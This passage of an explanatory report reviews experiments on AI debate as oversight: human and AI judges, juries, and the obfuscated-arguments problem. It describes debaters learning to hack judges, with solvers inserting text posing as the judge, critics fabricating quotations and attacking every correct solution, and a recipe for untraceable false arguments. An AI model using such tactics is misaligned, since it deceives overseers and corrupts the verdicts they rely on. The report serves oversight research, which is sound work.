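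Two other conditions in the same study allow a better estimate. In both, people read a debate and gave their own verdict before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent in one condition and from 50 to 54 percent in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding these people to the original 92 gives 324 judges, whose correct answers increased from 157 (48 percent) to 190 (59 percent). This larger group started close to 50 percent, so guessing again at random would barely have raised its accuracy. Its final accuracy was also clearly above chance.

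The only conditions that Carro and colleagues directly compare for human judges are two versions of debate. People judged either the claim they had just read about or a different claim about the same subject, and final accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. The published figures imply that 53 of 92 final judgments were correct with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The changes in accuracy favor debate more strongly, with a rise of 16 points against a fall of 2.5, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The study is therefore decent evidence that reading a debate helps and weak evidence that it helps more than questioning a consultant.

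Judges' final accuracy in both studies was far below the 84 to 88 percent that judges reached on hidden stories. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the lack of certified evidence is a likely reason. When an honest debater cites a study about masks, the opponent can cite a web page that contradicts it.

### Which judges changed their minds

Average accuracy can hide changes in judges' answers, because a judge who gives up a wrong answer cancels out one who gives up a right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 percent of sessions, in both debate and consultancy. But these judges dropped a correct answer in 22.9 percent of consultancies and only 8.6 percent of debates. For skeptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

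The worst results came when a consultant argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right. Half of them switched to the wrong answer (60 percent of the mainstream judges and 39 percent of the skeptics). Perhaps skeptics were more used to doubting a confident authority, though the study was not designed to test that. In a debate, the second speaker gives judges who start out right reasons to keep their answer.

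Debate was less effective against confident errors. Rahman and colleagues divided judges by how sure they had been of their first answer:

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers abandoned: debate | Right answers abandoned: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
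| Above 70% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

After a debate, judges who had been more than 70 percent sure of a wrong answer still gave it two times out of three. Consultancy corrected slightly more of these errors, but none of the differences in corrected errors is significant. Judges abandoned correct answers less often after debate than after consultancy, and this difference is significant at every level of confidence. So a leader who is confident and right is safer with two advisers than with one who may be lying, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the second adviser to help a leader who is confident and wrong.

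Carro and colleagues found larger corrections, but on subjects people had been much less sure about. Of the 45 judges who started with a false general picture, 9 chose the correct specific statement before the debate and 20 did so after it. Judges who started with a true picture improved from 29 to 33 out of 47. Neither change on its own is significant after statistical correction. Judges who started with a false picture were still wrong more often than right at the end of every condition in the study, with a best final score of 48 percent.

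### Confidence after hearing one side or both

People who listen to a single adviser can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate improved the average Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better). Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After three rounds with a consultant, the judges would have done better to answer 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 percent sure.

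Judges' confidence after a debate was still some guide to their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 percent. Raising the threshold to 85 percent added only one point and left barely a quarter of the verdicts. A leader could reasonably trust a confident verdict more than a hesitant one, but would be wrong to expect verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence to have an error rate of 15 percent or less.

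### When the judge believes that the adviser is usually right

The figures from Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how much judges' accuracy in consultancy falls because the consultant is wrong half of the time. Their judges were right in 84 percent of sessions with an honest consultant and 37 percent with a dishonest one. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant who was right 70 percent of the time, their accuracy would have been about 70 percent, the same as in debate. With a consultant who was right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy would have been 79 percent. The estimate is rough because people who know that an adviser is usually right will probably trust it more, even when it is wrong.

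*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines that kind of trust, which is a belief about the adviser rather than the topic. The researchers told 192 people that an AI system was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four difficult questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each person, the system's own answer was right on exactly three.

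Participants first guessed without help. Half of them then read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a single-turn debate. Everyone could then question a chatbot freely before giving a final answer. Because the two sides don't reply to each other, the experiment tests only whether seeing a case for both answers makes people less deferential.

Participants who had read both arguments moved less toward the system's answer, but with little overall benefit. They were right 73 percent of the time, against 69 percent for those who had not read the arguments, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the system got wrong. But the same participants had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. A likely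 explanation is that the arguments weakened their trust in the system's correct answers as well as its mistakes, and there were three times as many correct answers.

Overall, the participants were right 71 percent of the time, but they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the system's answer. Checking the answer themselves does not seem to protect people from wrong answers either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

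These results matter for a government whose AI adviser is right far more often than the officials who use it. Hearing the other side is most valuable on the few questions where the adviser is wrong, but on all the others it lowers officials' confidence in correct advice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad the rare mistakes are. A leader might as well accept the adviser's recommendation of a font for a government website, but an error in the case for a military strike could do far more harm than many small losses of confidence in correct advice.

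### Several judges instead of one

Governments often decide in groups, and researchers have proposed juries as a defense against debaters who exploit a judge's errors. Carro and colleagues tried two ways of combining human judges. To test voting, they took people who had separately read the same debate and later sorted them into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43 percent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, a difference of only two groups after the debate.

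Most of the benefit of voting comes from arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right 59 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 63 percent of the time. But if the members of a group are usually wrong, voting makes the group wrong even more often. In groups where most members had started with a false general picture, even the weighted vote was right only 44 percent of the time after the debate. A cabinet whose members were chosen for their shared outlook could easily be such a group.

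Discussion helped less than voting. In another condition, small groups of people who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a third arrangement, each person discussed the debate with two AI judges assigned to opposite sides, and accuracy rose by 3 points, which was not significant. The results suggest that ministers should write down their own verdicts before they start talking, although a few minutes of chat between strangers is very different from a cabinet meeting.

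### AI judges in place of people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use AI judges to predict how people with different beliefs will respond to a debate. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges and asked it to judge as that person. With these profiles, GPT-4o judged correctly in 78.5 percent of debates when the debaters also knew the judge's profile, and in 77.3 percent when they did not. The human judges were correct in 70.1 percent, and GPT-4o without a profile in 69.8 percent.

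The imitations were better judges, but they did not reproduce people's verdicts well. In debate, they gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating about 66 percent of the time, while GPT-4o without a character matched the person 68 percent of the time. Telling an AI judge that it is a vaccine skeptic does not appear to make it reach the conclusions a vaccine skeptic would draw from a debate.

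Carro and colleagues tested eight AI judges and got mixed results. Without assigned beliefs, the five strongest chose the correct statement about 85 to 93 percent of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and did no better with debate than with consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 47.5 percent. It was right 68 percent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27 percent when it came second, so its judgments depended heavily on the order of the arguments.

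Some models behaved even less like people when assigned a belief. When told to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further toward the false answer after debate, whereas people with false beliefs tended to move toward the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4 to 20 percent under the same instruction. Since the prompt included instructions both to keep to a belief and to revise it for good reasons, the results may reflect how each model handled confusing instructions.

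Panels of AI judges had a similar problem with conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned characters. An adviser's office that wants a second opinion from AI judges would therefore probably do better with a mix of models than with several copies of one.

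### How strong the judges' beliefs really were

None of these experiments shows how debate affects a judge who is deeply committed to one answer. Rahman and colleagues came closest, because they selected people with firm views about the pandemic. But the skeptics' first answers were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than the mainstream judges'. If the skeptics' general views had determined their answers to the specific claims, the difference should have been much larger.

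Many of the claims had little to do with what the skeptics rejected. Someone who thinks vaccines are useless may have no opinion on whether men produce more antibodies than women, or on how flight helped bats resist viruses. The results broken down by judges' confidence are better evidence about strong beliefs, but being sure of a fact is different from having a stake in it. A person can be 90 percent sure of a train time and drop the belief on seeing the timetable. No judge in these studies had campaigned on an answer or would lose an election by changing it. Classic studies of bias in how people read evidence used topics that people cared about more, but those topics had no known correct answers.

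The experiments show that people who hold a false view of a subject can still learn a particular fact about it. It is less clear whether their general view changes too. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people who read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim about the same subject. They were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent on the original claim before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the correction carries over, because people who judged the claim they had read about did no better. But 58 percent was not significantly above chance, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups was about 14 points either way. After a debate, a minister might concede that one figure was wrong but keep the view of the economy that had made it seem right.

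## Experiments in which debaters exploit the judge's errors

The judges in the experiments so far made many mistakes, but the debaters had little chance to learn which arguments caused them. A debater rewarded for every win will learn whatever wins, whether that is finding the flaw in the other side's case or using a phrase that this judge tends to believe. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by having the better case. An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that people are vulnerable to it, because rhetorical style moved their verdicts by about 9 percentage points. The studies that trained debaters to win used AI judges. Debate produced better answers in those studies, but the debater assigned to criticize also learned to mislead the judge when too little restrained it.

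### Why good average accuracy may not last

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons people make systematic errors when they rate AI systems. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can learn to cause them.

Suppose a judge decides 90 percent of debates correctly but nearly always believes a speaker who cites a numbered paragraph of a law. If speakers rarely cite one, this habit leads to very few wrong decisions. A system that has practiced on thousands of debates with this judge will cite one every time, and the 90 percent figure will no longer apply.

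In most experiments with human judges, the debaters had not trained against those judges. Even Khan and colleagues, who selected arguments for persuasiveness, relied on an AI system's prediction of what would persuade. Judges might do worse against debaters that had practiced on similar people.

Training on human ratings can teach an AI assistant which errors most people share, so it does not need to practice on a particular leader to exploit that leader's errors.

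### Four rhetorical styles in debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether the style of an argument can change human verdicts. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers had suspected most. Each side set out facts from the story, made its case and rebutted the other's, for six speeches in total. Both could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

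The 369 participants each judged one debate without seeing the story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the culprit. Four of the 68 debates were plain. In each of the other 64, one side argued in one of four styles:

| Style | What the debater does | Shift in verdicts toward that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Measures everything against a point from its opening | +9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
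| Verbosity | Argues at greater length, with more supporting detail | +11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | Puts ordinary facts into legal or technical language | +7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Relies on flawed reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's claim | +7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | | +8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The culprit's accuser used the style in half of the 64 debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. Swapping the sides separates the effect of the style from the strength of the case, so a style with no effect would win about 50 percent of the verdicts. The styled side won 174 of 297, or 58.6 percent, which is the 8.6-point shift. A shift this large would arise by chance in only about two of a thousand such experiments. The published totals imply that judges picked the culprit about 60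 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser used a style, but only about 43 percent when the other side did.

No single style had a significant effect, since at most 76 people judged each one, and the four estimates are too close together to rank. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which might have led a sensible judge to prefer them regardless of their length.

Liu and colleagues screened the debates before any participant saw them. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if the style won over at least one judge and turned none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of screened rhetoric, and unscreened jargon would probably have less effect. But a system trained to win would also keep what works and drop the rest, and it would search for much longer.

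The shift also depended heavily on which speaker used the style. In the plain debates, 71 percent of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 67 percent when the first speaker used a style and 50 percent when the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so part of this imbalance may be chance.

#### Judges who had little else to go on

Judges were right about half the time in both the plain and the styled debates. People who cannot tell from the evidence who is guilty have little reason to resist a well-presented case. Judges who can see verified quotations, like those in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, might be harder to sway. Liu and colleagues also had no condition with a single speaker, so their results show that an opponent does not remove the effect of style, but not whether an opponent weakens it.

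Judges were accurate 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41 percent of the time otherwise. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier. Using only four stories also weakens the experiment as a whole, because the margin of error reflects differences among judges but not among stories.

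Afterwards, only about 30 percent of participants could name the side that had used a style, and 11 percent could name the style itself. Among those who judged plain debates, 49 percent reported bias even though there was none. Participants who correctly named the side that had used a style had voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Noticing a style may protect a judge, but people may also tend to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Familiarity with the style made no difference, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time.

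Attention to physical evidence may have helped judges reach the right verdict. In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace, and the evidence against her is the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. One judge mentioned the heel marks but found the pockets more persuasive, after reading a verbose case against the colonel. In another story, though, judges who cited physical evidence did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they have not tested this.

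### Training against an AI judge

Liu and colleagues chose the styles and told the debaters to use them. To find out whether a system would discover such tricks by itself, researchers have to train it to win debates. This training takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so researchers use AI judges.

The first results were mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used debaters with no training in debate, and found that debate helped less when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training debaters on questions from QuALITY made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts at training had failed to do.

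*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used more capable models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both solver and critic. The solver wrote solutions to mathematics problems like those in a demanding American school competition, and the critic argued against those solutions. Nobody assigned the solver a wrong answer, so the critic often had to argue against a correct solution.

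Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, judged whether the solver's answer was right, voting eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself, and it did not learn during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them in these runs only to measure accuracy.

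When the solver was trained alone, so that the judge read only the solution, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. A solver rewarded using the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding a critic closed 45 percent of the gap between it and the solver trained alone.

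The gain in peak accuracy was small, at two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer than one whose accuracy later declines.

When the solver trained without a critic, it exploited the judge crudely by inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted claims without checking them. When the solver trained with a critic, it did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts.

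Slower learning may account for some of the difference. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the debates stable, and they trained the solver on only half of the training examples. Either change could delay hacking even if the critic had no effect.

When the researchers asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions to the same problem, without criticism of either, hacking set in faster than with a single solution. A leader who collects recommendations from two AI systems and follows the more convincing one is doing something similar.

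### Critics that mislead the judge

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticism and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer criticism. Kenton and colleagues then capped criticism at 50, 100 or 150 words, and their main results all come from capped debates. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge's errors by default unless something restrains them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

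Even under the cap, the critic learned to attack correct solutions. Its usual instructions were to confirm them, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely did because it gained nothing by agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

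One side experiment bears on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers used the true answers to reward the critic when it brought the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so knowing the truth was apparently not enough to persuade the judge of it.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that critics came to dominate more completely. The task was again competition mathematics, with copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, as debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and exceeded that of a solver trained alone with the same judge.

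In the longer version of these debates, however, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the solver at first, then attacked the solution in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic misled a stronger judge in the same way, but more slowly. The team treats these results as preliminary because they come from a single set of training runs.

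The two studies seem to contradict each other, because one reports that debate reduced hacking and the other reports that hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen debaters could already solve most of their problems before training. Wells and colleagues attribute the hacking to the rules of their debates, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. But the critic had both advantages in the main Google DeepMind experiment too, and the judge there remained reliable. The cap on criticism plausibly explains why, since the critic came to dominate in that experiment too when the cap was absent.

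Whether this kind of hacking matters depends on how people use debate. If debate is only a training method, answers may still improve even if the judge rejects many good ones, as happened for Wells and colleagues. But a prime minister who reads the debates needs the verdicts to be right. An AI critic that attacks every proposal equally fiercely doesn't help identify the bad ones, and a government that believed it would do very little.

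Longer debates may offer some protection against judge hacking. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had models make many attempts and kept the ones that did best with the judge, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Where this led to judge hacking, extra rounds of debate reduced it. Optimizing the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from having a fixed critic. However, debates with a fixed critic did no better than a solver alone in the Google DeepMind experiments, and it is not clear why the results differ.

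### When a critic helps

A critic can also fail without misleading anyone, if the judge learns nothing from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines when this happens. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. The debaters had no special training, and the judge could see the whole problem.

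Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect.

In the successful pairings, but not the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in the successful pairings also treated the critic's statements as claims to check, whereas those in the unsuccessful pairings checked much less once a critic had spoken and merely summarized the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially as the successful ones also involved the most capable models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a test on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and give a simpler condition,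 that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these debates, and a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. Gould and colleagues found extra rounds useful, but their debaters were under pressure to win, so rebuttals may matter mostly when a critic has learned to bluff.

If the same conditions hold for people, a second AI adviser will not help a minister who only compares the two advisers' reports. When the second adviser claims that a budget counts the same revenue twice, for example, someone has to check the budget tables.

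### Juries as a defense

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weakness of debate. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this concern in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the 2026 paper argues that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

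Recursive debate splits a claim into smaller claims and moves the dispute to one of them, repeating this until the judge can check the claim in dispute. This should help a judge who makes only occasional, random mistakes. But if most judges confuse a fall in inflation with a fall in prices, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward a claim that depends on the difference, so that the debate ends on a claim these judges will get wrong.

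A jury can help if its members make different mistakes, but a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge when most people would make the same mistake. If a trick fools each person 60 percent of the time, a nine-person jury whose members judge independently will reach the wrong verdict about 73 percent of the time. A debater trained against juries would presumably look for such tricks.

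Experiments with AI judges show how hard it is to make a panel diverse enough. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, so voting corrected few of them. Choosing members with different weaknesses might work better, but only if we know in advance which questions each member will get wrong. Mixing models did help in the panels that Carro and colleagues tested, though the members of those panels could confer.

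### From AI judges to human judges

Results from training debaters against AI judges are weak evidence about human judges, partly because some of the tricks would not work on people. A comment that pretends to come from the judge may confuse a language model, which receives the debate and its instructions as one stream of text, but a person would just find it odd. Length and emotional language are more worrying because they could plausibly work on people too.

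People also change as they judge, whereas the frozen AI judges did not. Some of Parrish and colleagues' participants gave up on the arguments once they had found them misleading. Such suspicion makes people harder for debaters to exploit through long practice, but suspicious judges may ignore honest arguments too. People may also be better judges to begin with, as they were in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, which would not be true of a person judging a far more capable AI system.

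The six AI judges that screened the styled debates about detective stories read the same texts as the human participants, so their verdicts can be compared directly. In the published verdicts, the AI judges chose the styled side 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people. The AI judges' figure is bound to be high, since Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had swayed at least one of them. The rhetoric still affected people, though less than it affected the AI judges. Rhetoric selected on people's own verdicts would probably affect them more.

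## Obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side can locate

Judge hacking depends on a judge who makes mistakes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a way to win debates that could work even on a careful judge. The dishonest debater makes a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has no particular step to attack. The researchers had found rules to counter several simpler tricks, but none to counter this one.

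### Debates about physics puzzles

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe debates they ran in the second half of 2019, in which people who knew some physics played the part of AI systems. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The debaters understood the physics better than the judges but had no text that the judges couldn't see, so these debates tested a skill gap instead of an information gap.

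The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the first debates, two people took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on the task. Workers recruited online often judged carelessly. The team later accepted only those who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

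For most of this work, the team debated among themselves, looked for a trick that beat the honest side, changed the rules to stop it and tried again. This is a good way to find weaknesses but gives little idea of how often they would matter. Barnes later told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

### Tricks that new rules could counter

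The first trick dishonest debaters used in free-text debates was to evade questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them or replying with new ones. When an honest debater asked whether uneven density in the ice would change the answer, the opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and then asked a new question instead of answering. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with.

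The team responded with a fixed form of recursive debate. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write a short argument of two to four claims, then object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate. The judge sees only one path through the argument and must assume that the unchallenged claims were true. Barnes told AXRP that such a transcript should not necessarily convince anyone by itself. It is good evidence only if the opponent would have attacked any false claim.

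A dishonest debater could also frame the problem in a misleading way and then say only true things about it, leaving the honest debater with no false claim to object to. Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer, as they explain in a follow-up at the end of the year, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

Shifting definitions were harder to stop. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does sink lower, but the total displacement need not increase. If it means the ice and air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The honest debater could not reliably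 explain the switch in a few hundred characters to a judge who found the subject confusing.

The team's answer was cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy a question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

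People cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question. A government could question actual copies of AI advisers, though not of human ones. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around it.

The debaters also needed a way to decide which claim to take up next. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of errors cannot tell which accusation is worth pursuing. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same pointless question. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the error is will regain those points when the debate reaches it, while a dishonest debater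 attacking a sound argument will keep losing points because there is no error to find.

The team needed a different correction for exaggerated certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater will look better 98 percent of the time, whenever the claim turns out to be true. The team therefore replaced simple wins with a scoring rule that, like the logarithmic score, heavily penalizes the rare error.

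### The problem that the rules did not fix

Most of these rules work by helping an honest debater show the judge where the error is, so they help much less when the debater does not know.

Barnes encountered such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would have higher pressure and so push the water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the faulty step. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But then the judge would have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which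 debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. (In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.) Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which claim to attack. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, which produces four claims with one error among them, then eight, and so on.

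In an ordinary debate, the uncertain statements also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Their published examples include arguments about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

An honest debater facing such an argument can say only that there must be an error somewhere. Unfortunately, a dishonest debater can say the same thing about a sound argument:

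| | Sound argument, which a dishonest opponent denies | Obfuscated argument, which an honest opponent denies |
|---|---|---|
| What its defender says | An error is very unlikely | An error is very unlikely |
| What the opponent says | There is an error, but I can't find it | There is an error, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | The step is correct | The step is almost always correct |

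The dishonest debater can undermine debate without winning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by UK AISI, describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw. Barnes told AXRP that debates would be useless if they always ended in draws.

With an obfuscated argument, even the dishonest debater may not know where the error is, which makes it different from hiding evidence, as dishonest consultants successfully did with the science fiction stories. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes stalling, in which a debater makes misleading points that take a long time to refute until the judge runs out of patience. An honest debater can defeat stalling if the judge is willing to listen for longer, but more time doesn't help against an obfuscated argument when the honest debater has no refutation to offer.

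### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which nobody has found.

The debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, and presents a primality test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it does not, and claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which. A debater who could do so could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody has managed to factor RSA-2048.

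To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the two sides argue only about where the smaller factor is, so that exactly one of the two halves is false at each split. The dishonest debater picks each dividing point so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater has to challenge one half and, according to the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), "can do no better than random guessing".

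The honest debater's chance of having guessed every split correctly is 1/2 after one split, 1/4 after two, and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, after ten. A single wrong guess loses the debate, because from then on the honest debater is attacking true claims. Even if the two sides held the debate a hundred times, the honest debater would have only about a 9 percent chance of guessing all ten splits correctly at least once. If each split halved the range, more than 10³⁰⁵ numbers would still remain after ten correct guesses, and reaching the factor would take about a thousand more splits.

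An error is only slightly easier to find when an argument contains several. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice of which part to examine next excludes about half of the remaining errors. If 8 errors are scattered among 1,024 steps, a random path ends at one of them only 1 time in 128.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat a real debate. The proof that the test works is fairly short, so an error in it would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If the dishonest debater cannot point to an error, the judge has good reason to think the proof has none. In the physics debates, the two sides' arguments did not differ in any such obvious way.

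### Why the obvious remedies fail

A judge who distrusted long arguments in which every step has to be right would often distrust honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles. Each contained around 30 questions and answers when less than half complete, and an error in any one of many steps could have ruined the conclusion.

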